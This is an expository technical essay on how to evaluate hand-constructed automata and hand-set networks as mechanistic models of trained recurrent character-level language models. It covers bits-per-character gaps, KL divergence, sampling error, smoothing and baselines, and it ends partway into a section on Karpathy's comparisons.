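# Evaluating hand-constructed mechanistic models of trained recurrent language models

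## What is a hand-constructed model of a trained recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. Such networks can learn to predict text character by character. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts their weights in small steps to improve the predictions. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

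A hand-constructed model is a machine that a researcher builds to test a mechanistic account of a trained network, that is, a claim about which internal states and steps produce the network's predictions. The researcher builds the machine to work as the account describes, then compares it with the original network. The machine may be a finite automaton, an ordinary program, or a second network whose weights the researcher chose by reasoning instead of training. If the account is right and leaves out nothing important, the two should make similar predictions. In formulas, M stands for the trained network and E for the hand-constructed model.

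According to the course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), McCulloch and Pitts wrote about "nerve nets with circles" in 1943, and Kleene recast them as finite automata in 1956.

### Predicting the next character

Given the characters so far, the network must assign a probability to every character that could come next. The set-up in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) is typical. With an alphabet of K characters, each character enters the network as a vector of K numbers, all zero except for a 1 in that character's place. The network then updates its hidden state:

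h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t)

Here x_t is the character just read, h_(t-1) is the hidden state before it, and f is the same function at every step. In the simplest design, the Elman network, f multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new character by another, adds the two results and a constant vector, and passes each number through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

h_t = σ(U h_(t-1) + V x_t + b)

A further matrix turns h_t into K scores, one for each possible next character. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training lowers the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the actual next character. With base-2 logarithms, this average is the bits per character (BPC), and lower is better.

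Many of the networks in this literature are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which carry a second vector, the memory cell, and update it mostly by scaling and adding instead of recomputing it. Gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each character, set how much of the cell to keep, how much new material to add and how much to pass on to the hidden state. LSTMs can be large. A character-level LSTM in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) had an alphabet of 49 symbols and about 4.3 million weights.

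### One two-state machine in four versions

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, an alphabet, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and character. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state at every 1, and stays in the same state at every 0. It accepts the string if it ends in "odd".

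This parity machine sorts strings and predicts nothing. A probabilistic automaton also attaches a probability to each transition, so that it can generate text or forecast it. (For strings that end, each state also has a probability of stopping.) Keep the two states and the switching, and add these numbers:

| State | Next character | Probability | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 1/2 | even |
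| even | 1 | 1/2 | odd |
| odd | 0 | 0 | never occurs |
| odd | 1 | 1 | even |

The output is a stream called the Even process, in which every completed run of 1s has even length. If the last twenty characters were all 1s, the next may be a coin toss or a certain 1, depending on where the run began. No fixed number of recent characters is always enough to tell which, so, as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) points out, no finite Markov model generates the process. One bit of memory is enough to generate it. A softmax network with finite scores can closely approximate this table but not match it exactly, because softmax never outputs an exact zero.

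In a weighted automaton, the numbers on the transitions need not be probabilities. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) defines them as real numbers. The weight of a path is the product of its starting weight, the numbers on its transitions, and its final weight. The weight of a string is the sum of the weights of all paths that spell it. Suppose all four parity transitions have weight 1, the machine starts only in "even", and the final weight is 1 for "odd" and 0 for "even". Strings with an odd number of 1s then receive weight 1, and all others receive 0. Because weights can be negative, an automaton with a single state can also compute parity by multiplying by -1 at each 1 and by 1 at each 0. It gives odd strings weight -1 and even strings weight 1, without needing an "odd" state.

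A hidden Markov model has states that change at random and emit characters, and an observer sees only the characters. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) presents the Even process in this form, with one matrix of transition probabilities for each character. An observer who joins midway and sees a 0 can be sure that the state is now "even", but one who has seen only 1s must assign a probability to each state. Discrete hidden Markov models have the same expressive power as probabilistic automata in general, including nondeterministic ones, in which the current state and character do not determine the next state. In a recurrent network, the current hidden state and character always determine the next hidden state. Svete and Cotterell prove that Elman networks whose units are either on or off can represent exactly the distributions that deterministic probabilistic automata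 can.

### Three ways to obtain a stand-in

The most direct way to build such a model is to write an automaton or a program by hand. For a network trained on the Even process, the model can be the table above or a short program that stores one bit and flips it at every 1.

A researcher can also set the weights of a network by hand, which keeps the model closer in form to the trained network. Even parity takes some care, because the new state is the exclusive-or of the old state and the character, and a single layer of units cannot compute that function. The course notes solve this with one hidden unit for each pair of state and character, so four for parity. The same method, which goes back to Minsky, works for any finite automaton. *Deductron* translates a conventional program for recognising simple cases of cursive script into a recurrent network, and calls for translation in the other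 direction too, from network to readable program. Constructions like these establish what a network could do, but Svete and Cotterell think training is unlikely to arrive at theirs, since trained networks tend to use dense representations, with information spread over many units.

The remaining way is to let an algorithm produce the automaton. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, use a particularly simple method. They run the network on many strings and count each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton. For each state they record the network's output and where each further character leads. Two strings that produce the same hidden state share an automaton state, because the network can no longer treat them differently. If at some point every transition leads to a state already on the list, the automaton is complete. Other algorithms group hidden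 states that are close together, or query the network. None of these algorithms label the states, and until someone works out what each one means, such as "odd so far", the automaton describes the network more than it explains it.

### What should the stand-in match?

Researchers may evaluate a hand-constructed model on whether it performs the task, matches the trained network's predictions, or matches the network's internal steps. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on another.

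Work on rule extraction has long distinguished between how well an extracted model performs the task and how closely it matches the network. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) measures an extracted automaton's accuracy on test strings separately from its fidelity, meaning its agreement with the network it came from. A faithful model must make the same errors as the network, so a model of a next-character predictor must reproduce the network's inaccurate probabilities as well as its accurate ones.

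A hand-constructed model can produce the same outputs as the trained network through different internal steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. Its stricter notion, explanatory faithfulness, requires the explanation's intermediate states to closely match the network's intermediate activations over a stated distribution of inputs. Automata theory makes a similar distinction. Two language models are weakly equivalent if they give every string the same probability, and strongly equivalent, roughly, if their sequences of actions also correspond one to one.

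A hand-constructed model can perform a task perfectly and still be a poor model of a network trained on that task. van Rossem and Saxe trained networks to output the parity of a string (the parity itself, not the next character). When the training set was too small or the initial weights too large, the networks fitted every training string but did no better than chance on strings of length 100. A two-state parity machine is correct at any length, so it agrees with one of these failed networks on only about half of the long strings and is useless for predicting the network's outputs there. It also gets the network's steps wrong, because the network had learned a tree with a separate state for each string, not "even" and "odd" states to switch between. Checking the machine against the correct answers would reveal neither problem, and nor would comparing its outputs with the network's on the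 training strings, since the network got those right.

The same thing can happen in prediction. A network trained on the Even process might track parity through the first ten 1s of a run and then lose track, giving both characters probability 1/2. The two-state automaton keeps tracking parity on longer runs, so it predicts better than this network but describes it less accurately. With the probabilities in the table, only one run in 64 goes past ten 1s (counting the empty runs between neighbouring 0s), so an average over ordinary text from this source would barely show the difference.

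A hand-constructed model can match a trained network on every output and still compute those outputs through different steps. For example, a program can determine whether a binary string has an odd number of 1s by flipping a bit at every 1, or by counting the 1s and taking the remainder on division by two. Both methods give the same answer for every string, so comparing outputs can't show which one a program uses.

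*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a recurrent network with 432 parameters, trained to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, which it does with 95.3% accuracy. After understanding some of its neurons, the researchers extended the idea into a hand-built network that reaches 99%. The two networks must therefore give different answers on at least 3.7% of inputs. ARC also reports that most of the trained network's hidden neurons have no established counterpart in the hand-built one. The hand-built network's higher accuracy is much stronger evidence that the researchers understood the task than that they understood the trained network.

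Matching internal steps is a matter of degree, though, and depends on how finely one looks. In van Rossem and Saxe's experiments, the parity networks that generalised ended up with far more than two states. Many were redundant, meaning that they led to the same outputs as each other whatever input followed, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced them all to "even" and "odd". The two-state machine therefore seems to be a correct but coarse description of such a network. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, found a mismatch in the other direction. They trained networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages (the kind that finite automata recognise) and tried to read off, from each hidden state, the corresponding state of the smallest correct automaton. This worked only moderately well, but it improved when they merged small groups of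 the automaton's states, which suggests that the networks had blurred together states that the correct automaton keeps separate. All of these languages are small and artificial, so the results may not hold for networks trained on natural text.

### Why recurrent networks invite this treatment

A recurrent network updates a hidden state of fixed size with a fixed function, much as an automaton moves from its current state to the next using a fixed table. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, resemble automata much less because they compute each prediction from all the earlier characters instead of from one running summary. Van Rossem and Saxe found that merging of states produced finite automata in their recurrent networks, but they found no clear sign of this merging in the hidden layer of a small transformer, only a similar pattern in its attention matrix.

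A recurrent network running on a real computer is a finite automaton. The computer stores each of the D numbers in the hidden state with a fixed number of bits, k, so the whole state is one of 2^(kD) possible bit patterns. The current pattern and the next character determine the next pattern, as in a deterministic automaton's transition table. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states this equivalence as a proposition. For an LSTM, D has to include the memory cell. Many of the states may be unreachable, so 2^(kD) is an upper limit. The fixed precision matters because, with unlimited precision and extra steps after the input ends, a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine.

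The proposition doesn't explain what any particular network has learned, because it holds for every recurrent network, including an untrained one with random weights. The automaton would also be far too large to write out. A network of 100 units at 32 bits each has up to 2^3200 states, a number with 964 digits. Svete and Cotterell describe recurrent networks as very compact representations of large automata, so writing out the automaton would replace a short description with an impossibly long one. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that calling a component "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial.

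An explanatory model would be a small automaton whose states a person can name, together with a rule that assigns each of the network's hidden states to one of them. An exact automaton of this kind exists for parity, but there is little reason to expect one for natural text. Linguists since Chomsky have held that human language is not finite-state, even if finite machines can model large parts of it. Any machine small enough to understand will also probably merge hidden states that the network treats differently. Its predictions will then differ from the network's, and whoever evaluates it must decide how large a difference is acceptable.

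## What does a gap in bits per character measure?

The simplest way to compare a hand-built model E with a trained network M is to run both over the same text and subtract M's bits per character (BPC) from E's. This score gap compares how well the two models predict the text. A gap near zero doesn't establish that the account behind E is right, because two models can predict a text equally well while disagreeing at every character.

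### From code length to bits per character

Let x_1 to x_T be the characters of a text. At each position a model Q, which may be M or E, gives some probability to the character that actually came next. Its score is

BPC(Q) = -(1/T) Σ_t log2 Q(x_t | x_1 ... x_(t-1))

A character that Q gave probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the sum, and one that Q gave probability 1/8 adds 3 bits. A model that gives all 49 characters in an alphabet equal probability scores log2 49, or about 5.6 bits per character, on any text. The LSTM with that alphabet in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* scored between 1.24 and 1.32 on unseen newspaper text, depending on how it was trained and tested.

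The bits in BPC are the same bits that measure file size. Arithmetic coding turns any next-character predictor into a file compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one slice per character, each as wide as the model's probability for that character. It keeps the slice for the character that occurred, then divides that slice in the same way for the next character, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final interval equals the probability that the model gave to the whole text, and the encoder writes a binary number that identifies this interval. A decoder with the same model can recover the text by repeating the same divisions. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the code is at most 2 bits longer than minus log2 of the text's probability. Over a million characters those 2 bits are negligible, so the BPC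 is effectively the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of characters. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that training a model to lower its log loss is the same as training it to compress.

Bits per character measures the size of the compressed text, excluding the model. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, also counts the size of the decompression program. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* trained a 21.3-million-weight LSTM on the same data. Storing its weights at 32 bits each would add almost 7 bits for every byte of text. A hand-built automaton may be thousands of times smaller than the network it imitates, but the gap in bits per character doesn't reflect that difference.

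Papers report the same quantity in several units. Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which give nats, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Perplexity per character is 2 to the power of the BPC, and perplexity per word is 2 to the power of the bits per word. Words in the newspaper test set average about 5.6 characters, so BPC scores of 1.32 and 1.24 correspond to word perplexities of 167 and 124. A fixed gap in BPC therefore corresponds to a fixed ratio of perplexities, not a fixed difference.

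Bits per byte equals bits per character only where each character takes one byte. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) point out in *Learning to Learn a Language* that in the common UTF-8 encoding, a character takes one byte in the Latin script, two in Arabic, and three in Devanagari, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. So a score of 1 bit per byte on Chinese text is about 3 bits per character. The Wikipedia LSTM predicted bytes, so its published "bits-per-character" scores are strictly bits per byte.

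### Two distances to the text

Let p be the source of the text, meaning the true probability of each next character in each context. In a given context, the expected cost of a character under Q is

Σ_x p(x) log2 (1/Q(x)) = Σ_x p(x) log2 (1/p(x)) + Σ_x p(x) log2 (p(x)/Q(x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source, H(p), which no predictor can avoid. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to Q, KL(p||Q), which is zero if Q equals p and positive otherwise. *Physics-Aware, Shannon-Optimal Compression via Arithmetic Coding for Distributional Fidelity* (2026) makes the same split for compressed data, where the bits above the entropy measure the mismatch between model and source.

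Subtracting M's expected cost from E's removes the entropy, which is the same for both. Averaged over contexts, this leaves

expected score gap = KL(p||E) - KL(p||M)

Nobody knows the entropy of English, so neither distance on the right can be measured separately. The gap can be computed from just the text and the two models. But it is the difference between the models' distances to the source, so it doesn't measure how far M and E are from each other.

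Take the Even process in its "even" state, where the next character is a fair coin toss. Suppose that M gives 1 a probability of 0.6 there, and E gives it 0.4. Whichever character comes next, one model gave it 0.6 and the other 0.4, and over many tosses each model is on the better side half the time. Both average

1/2 log2 (1/0.6) + 1/2 log2 (1/0.4) ≈ 1.03 bits

so the score gap is zero. The divergence between them is not:

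KL(M||E) = 0.6 log2 (0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log2 (0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.117 bits

Each model is only about 0.029 bits from the source. They err in opposite directions, though, and so are four times as far from each other as either is from the truth. (For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in probability, so twice the difference gives four times the divergence.)

Other choices of p, M and E show how loosely the two measures are connected:

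| True probability of a 1 | Under M | Under E | Score gap (bits) | KL(M\|\|E) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | -0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.66 | 0.005 |

The expected gap is the average of log2 (M(x)/E(x)) with each character weighted by p(x). KL(M||E) averages the same log ratio but weights each character by M(x). The two are equal when M equals p, as in the row with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. A network that has learned a small formal language almost perfectly is close to this case, so its score gap is a fair substitute for the divergence. For a network trained on natural text, nobody can check how close M is to p.

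The gap can also exaggerate how much two models disagree. In the table's last row, both models give a 1 a probability near zero, although it turns up one time in ten. E's probability for it is a hundred times smaller than M's, which greatly increases E's bits per character on the actual text, even though E's predictions are almost the same as M's.

Disagreements can also cancel when the gap is averaged over contexts. If E predicts better than M inside quotation marks and worse outside them, the gains offset the losses and the overall gap may be tiny. KL(M||E) is never negative, so its values in different contexts can't cancel when averaged.

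### A negative gap

The gap is negative when E scores better than M. This is a success for the account only if the aim was to predict the text. If M and E made the same predictions, the gap would be exactly zero, so a negative gap, like a positive one, proves that they differ. In the table, E gives the correct probability of 0.5 while M gives 0.6. The gap is -0.029 bits, and the divergence is about the same size. A hand-built model that outperforms the network has left out some of the network's mistakes, which a faithful model would reproduce.

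The disagreement can be far larger than the gap. One example is the network described earlier, which tracks parity through the first ten 1s of a run and then gives both characters probability 1/2. If it is otherwise perfect and E is the exact two-state automaton, the network does worse than E only after an odd number of 1s greater than ten. The next character there is certain to be a 1, so giving it probability 1/2 adds one bit of loss. These positions make up one character in 96 of the Even process, so the automaton scores about 0.667 BPC and the network about 0.677, a gap of -0.01. But in each of these positions the network assigns probability 1/2 to a 0 and the automaton assigns it probability zero, so KL(M||E) is infinite. The gap doesn't reflect this because the source never produces a 0 in these positions.

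### Measuring the disagreement directly

The divergence from the network replaces the text's verdict with the network's own predictions. Run M and E over the same real text, compute KL(M||E) between their next-character distributions at every position, and take the mean:

D = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_x M(x | context t) log2 [M(x | context t) / E(x | context t)]

KL divergence uses each model's whole distribution, while the score uses only the probability of the character that occurred. If M and E both gave that character a probability of 0.3, they score the same at that position, even if M spread the rest over vowels and E spread it over punctuation marks. For this reason, *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) uses KL divergence rather than loss to measure how a language model's predictions change when it sees less of the preceding text.

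It is also less noisy. In the coin-toss example, comparing the two distributions once gives exactly 0.117 bits, whichever character comes next. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that in experiments that disable parts of a network, closeness to the original network's predictions takes far fewer samples to estimate than loss on the actual text, especially when the text is hard to predict.

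The other direct measure uses text generated by M. Each character is sampled from M's predicted distribution and fed back in as the next input. Both models then score the text, and the gap is E's bits per character minus M's. M is now the source, so the gap identity applies with M in place of p. KL(M||M) is zero, so the expected gap is exactly KL(M||E).

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) analyses this estimate, which is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample and can be negative, although a true divergence never is. With 100 tosses from the 0.6/0.4 example, about one sample in sixty would give a negative figure. The paper proposes an estimate that combines the two approaches by generating text from M and computing the exact divergence between the two next-symbol distributions at each position, instead of using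 only the symbol drawn. This estimate is also right on average, is never negative, and has a variance no larger than that of the simple one. The paper tests it by comparing GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews with the model before fine-tuning. On a divergence of 6.76, one sample per prompt gave a standard deviation of 0.11, against 0.16 for the simple method. The new estimate needs little extra computation, because both models already compute all the probabilities.

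E may match M better on real text than on generated text, or the reverse, because the two provide different contexts. Real text tests the account on the kind of input that M learned from. Generated text also includes contexts that only M's own errors would produce, such as invented words and, for the network that loses track of parity, runs of 1s with odd length. An automaton built for the true language may have no transition for these. An account that covers only normal operation can reasonably be tested on real text alone, but one meant to describe the network as a generator needs to hold up on both kinds of text.

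A gap or a divergence can come from the wrong states or from the wrong probabilities on the right states. Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, converted a word-level LSTM trained on broadcast news into an automaton with a fixed set of states, choosing the transition probabilities to minimise the divergence from the LSTM. On test text the LSTM had a perplexity of 60.5 and the automaton 140.8, a gap of about 1.2 bits per word. They then fitted the automaton's probabilities to the test text itself, which gives close to the best score possible with those states. The perplexity was still 121.1, or 1.0 bit per word above the LSTM. Most of the gap therefore came from the states, which record at most the last two words. The same check would work for a hand-built automaton.

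### Perplexity ratios on two kinds of text

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, trained recurrent networks on 48 artificial languages from the PAutomaC competition, each generated by a probabilistic automaton or hidden Markov model with 6 to 73 states. They extracted weighted automata from each network using an algebraic procedure called spectral extraction. They then scored network and automaton on 1,000 test strings from the original generator and on 2,000 strings sampled from the network.

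For each set, they divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's. A ratio of 1 means equal scores, and a ratio above 1 means that the automaton predicted better. They also used NDCG5 to measure how well the automaton's five top-ranked next symbols match the network's. NDCG5 adds up the network's probabilities for those five symbols, giving less weight to the ones the automaton ranks lower, and divides by the highest total possible, so a perfect match scores 1.

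| PAutomaC problem | Best ratio, target data | Best ratio, network data | Best NDCG5, target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 34 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.574 |
| 21 | 1.047 | 0.966 | 0.542 |
| 47 | 0.939 | 0.798 | 0.485 |
| 18 | 0.745 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| 9 | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.792 |

Ayache and colleagues describe the automata as remarkably close to the networks on all but problems 9 and 18. Their results also show a limit of comparing the two on target data. Of the 47 problems in their table of best results, 23 have a ratio above 1 on target data, meaning the best automaton predicted the language better than the network it came from. No problem has a ratio above 1 on network data, which is consistent with the gap identity, since no model should predict the network's output better than the network itself.

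Problem 21 is the clearest case. In perplexity, the automaton beat the network by nearly 5% on target data (a ratio of 1.047) but fell more than 3% short on network data, and no automaton extracted for that problem had an NDCG5 above 0.542. Each figure in the table is the best over many automata of different sizes, so the 1.047 and the 0.542 belong to different ones. But the automaton with the 1.047 ratio still had an NDCG5 no higher than 0.542, so its ranking of next symbols was often quite unlike the network's. Problem 34 shows the same thing with a ratio of almost exactly 1.

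These ratios don't convert into gaps in BPC. Ayache and colleagues computed perplexity over whole strings and counted each string in the evaluation set in proportion to its probability under the target or the network, so common strings dominate. This matters because spectral extraction can give a string a negative weight, which has no logarithm. They replaced every negative weight with 10^-30, which affected 41% of the test strings for problem 34. They argue that the network must assign such strings extremely low probability, since otherwise the perplexity would have been enormous. In an ordinary average, where every string counts equally, each replacement would add about 100 bits to the sum. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid negative weights with a method that always yields a proper probabilistic automaton,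 although that alone does not rule out zero probabilities.

### Sampling error

A score gap from a finite text is an estimate. Because both models predict the same characters, the right thing to analyse is the difference at each position:

d_t = log2 M(x_t | context t) - log2 E(x_t | context t)

The gap is the mean of these differences. If the differences are independent and have standard deviation s, the standard error of the gap is s/√T. With s = 0.5 bits and a million characters, the standard error is 0.0005 bits, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.001 bits on either side of the gap.

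Treating the two scores as independent would give a much larger standard error. Suppose each model's loss per character has a standard deviation of 2 bits, because some characters are harder to predict than others, and the two models' losses have a correlation of 0.97. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.5 bits. Ignoring the correlation gives 2.8 bits, which makes the standard error nearly six times too large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for comparing language models on the same questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

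However, the simple formula understates the standard error because characters in a text are not independent. If E lacks a mechanism for web addresses, for example, it will do badly on thirty characters in a row, so a million characters provide less information than a million independent trials. In the extreme case where the differences within each stretch of 100 characters are all equal, the text is equivalent to only 10,000 independent observations, and the standard error rises from 0.0005 to 0.005 bits. Miller found a smaller effect in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. These figures come from question-answering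 tests of large models, so they show that the problem is common but not how large it is for character prediction.

The usual remedy is to resample in blocks. This method divides the test text into long consecutive blocks and sums the differences within each. It then draws blocks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and computes the mean difference per character. After a thousand or more such draws, the standard deviation of the resulting means estimates the standard error. Resampling whole blocks preserves the dependence within each one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related items in the same way. The divergence D needs the same treatment because its values at neighbouring positions are also related.

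Blocks should be longer than the stretch over which the differences stay correlated, which can be long for networks trained on natural text. Krause (2018), in *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, opened a double square bracket in a Wikipedia-style text and found that it still affected the network's predictions 1,000 characters later. Blocks of 10,000 characters would be comfortably longer than that, but a million-character text has only 100 of them, so the estimated standard error would be rather uncertain. Trying several block lengths can show where the standard error stops growing. For a collection of articles, each article is a natural block.

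A small standard error shows that a gap is real, but not that it is large enough to count against the account. That depends partly on the share of the gap closed, which is the fraction of M's advantage over a simple baseline that E also achieves.

### Scores that cannot be subtracted

All of this assumes that both models predicted the same characters from the same information. Published scores often don't meet this condition, so a gap between scores from different papers can come entirely from how the models were tested.

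One reason is how the text was prepared. Krause's network scored 1.70 on the raw Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper articles, while an earlier network had scored 1.41 on a processed version. That version was all in lower case, with punctuation removed, numbers replaced by the letter N, and all but 10,000 words replaced by a single marker. Names and numbers are among the hardest things to predict, and Krause thought his network would probably have matched 1.41 on the easier text. Even tiny changes to the alphabet can affect the score. In his Wikipedia experiments, the software failed to recognise about 0.4% of the characters and dropped them. He calculated that encoding each one as a full byte would have raised his score by as much as 0.03 BPC, which is sixty times the idealised standard error of 0.0005.

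The choice of test text has similar effects. Krause lists published Wikipedia scores from 1.33 to 1.67 bits per character, but some of the experiments kept the XML markup and others removed it. Markup is easier to predict than prose, so the same model gets a lower score on a file with more markup. Some experiments trained on 1.4 billion characters and tested on a subset of 100 million, while others split the 100 million between training and testing.

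The gap also depends on when each model's hidden state is reset. The Wikipedia LSTM in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* read its data in sequences of 100 bytes but reset its state only after every 100 sequences, so it could draw on up to 10,000 bytes of earlier text. If E starts afresh every 100 bytes while M carries its state on, part of the gap measures the difference in memory that the experimenter allowed them. A badly placed reset can also make an exact automaton give zero probability to a symbol that the source often produces. If the two-state machine is reset to "even" in the middle of a run when the true state is "odd", the next 1 moves it to "odd", where it gives 0 no probability, but the source is now in "even" and produces a 0 half the time.

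Some experimenters also let the network's weights change during the test, a practice called dynamic evaluation. The network predicts a stretch of text, learns from it, and then predicts the next. On Wikipedia, this improved the LSTM's score from 1.67 to 1.33 bits per character, since each article repeats its own names and topics. A hand-built model with fixed probabilities doesn't learn during the test, and a mechanistic account of a fixed set of weights doesn't cover that learning. M's weights should therefore stay fixed in tests of such an account.

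If E gives probability zero to even one character that occurs, its BPC is infinite, however well it predicts the rest. The divergence from the network is even harder to keep finite. Suresh and colleagues show that the divergence from a source model to an automaton is finite only if the automaton accepts every string that the source model can produce. A softmax network gives every character some probability, so it can produce every string, and its divergence to any automaton with a forbidden character is infinite.

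The standard repair is smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into E's predictions:

E'(x) = (1 - λ) E(x) + λ/K

where K is the size of the alphabet. With λ = 0.001, smoothing adds at most 0.0014 bits to the cost of any character that E allowed. With 49 characters, one that E ruled out now costs about 15.6 bits instead of infinitely many.

The choice of λ can decide the result, though. For the network that loses track of parity after ten 1s, the average divergence on Even-process text is about 0.09 bits per character if the smoothed automaton gives a forbidden 0 a probability of 10^-6, and about 0.51 if the probability is 10^-30. Only the smoothing differs between the two cases. A divergence for a smoothed automaton should therefore be reported with its λ, and preferably for several values of λ.

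## How much of the score do simple baselines already reach?

Suppose a hand-built model scores 1.56 bits per character (BPC) and the trained network scores 1.50. Whether that 0.06 gap is small depends on how a much cruder model scores on the same text. If the best table of common letter sequences scores 2.00, the hand-built model has captured most of the network's advantage over the table, but if the table scores 1.58, the hand-built model has barely improved on it. The comparison therefore needs a baseline that predicts the same text without the proposed mechanism.

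### From guessing to longest match

Uniform guessing over an alphabet of 87 characters has a loss of 6.44 bits per character. A single-character frequency model assigns each character a probability equal to its share of the training text, regardless of what came before. Its loss on English letters is a little over 4 bits per character.

An n-gram model predicts the next character by looking up the last n−1 characters in the training text and counting what followed them. A bigram model therefore looks back one character and a trigram model two. Longer contexts are more informative but rarer, and raw counts give zero probability to any character that never followed the context in the training text. Smoothing fixes this by taking a little probability from the characters that did follow and redistributing it according to shorter contexts. Kneser-Ney is the standard smoothing method.

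A longest-match model uses a context of variable length. It finds the longest stretch of text ending at the current position that also occurs in the training data, and predicts from what followed it there. File compressors use related ideas. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and PPMd predicts from contexts of several lengths, updating its counts as it processes the file.

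These methods go a long way. On source code, the byte-level transformer that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained scores 1.54 bits per byte, against 8 for uniform guessing, 3.76 for a bigram model, 2.40 for gzip and 1.82 for PPMd. PPMd contains no rules about brackets or variables, yet it covers 96% of the distance from uniform guessing to the transformer. (PPMd and this transformer both adapt to the file as they read. If a trained network can't do that, a baseline with fixed counts is a fairer comparison.)

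### The share of the gap closed

Let B, E and M stand for the BPC of the baseline, the hand-built model and the trained network on the same text. The share of the gap closed is

share = (B - E) / (B - M)

It is 0 if the hand-built model does no better than the baseline and 1 if it scores as well as the network. With M at 1.50 and E at 1.56, the result depends heavily on B:

| Baseline BPC | B - E | B - M | Share of the gap closed |
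|---|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 2.54 | 2.60 | 98% |
| 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 88% |
| 1.58 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 25% |

Every row uses the same hand-built model. A weak baseline adds the same large amount to both B - E and B - M, which pushes the share towards 100%. A baseline of 4.10, roughly the level of single-character frequencies in English, would make almost any competent model look like a nearly complete account.

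DNA is an extreme case. On a bacterial genome, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's transformer scores 1.94 bits per byte, and a model that gives each of the four letters probability 1/4 scores 2.00. The four-letter model therefore closes 99% of the gap between uniform guessing over all 256 byte values and the transformer. If the gap is measured from their bigram baseline (1.99) instead, the four-letter model's share is about -20%, because it scores slightly worse than the bigram. The bigram also beats gzip (2.25) and PPMd (2.09) on this file, so it is worth running several baselines, as the most elaborate isn't always the strongest.

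A share should therefore come with the name of its baseline, which should be the strongest available model that lacks the claimed mechanism. If the claim is that the network remembers an opening quotation mark for hundreds of characters, a well-smoothed n-gram model with a long context is a good choice, because it predicts short-range patterns well but its context doesn't reach back to the quotation mark. If the claim is about how the network completes common words, a baseline with a shorter context would be better, because the long-context n-gram model can complete them too.

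Strong baselines have a cost, which is that B - M becomes small and sampling error matters more. If B - M is 0.05 bits and the standard error of E's score gap is 0.005, the share is uncertain by about 10 percentage points from that source alone. The share also inherits the main weakness of the score gap: E can close all of it while making different predictions from M. A version based on divergence avoids this:

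1 - KL(M||E) / KL(M||B)

This reaches 1 only if E's predictions match the network's. The two versions have the same expected value on text that the network generated.

### Tolstoy and the Linux kernel

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li compared character-level networks with n-gram models on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. The novel has about 3.3 million characters, with 87 distinct characters, and the kernel code has about 6.2 million, with 101 distinct characters. They held out roughly 300,000 characters of each text for testing.

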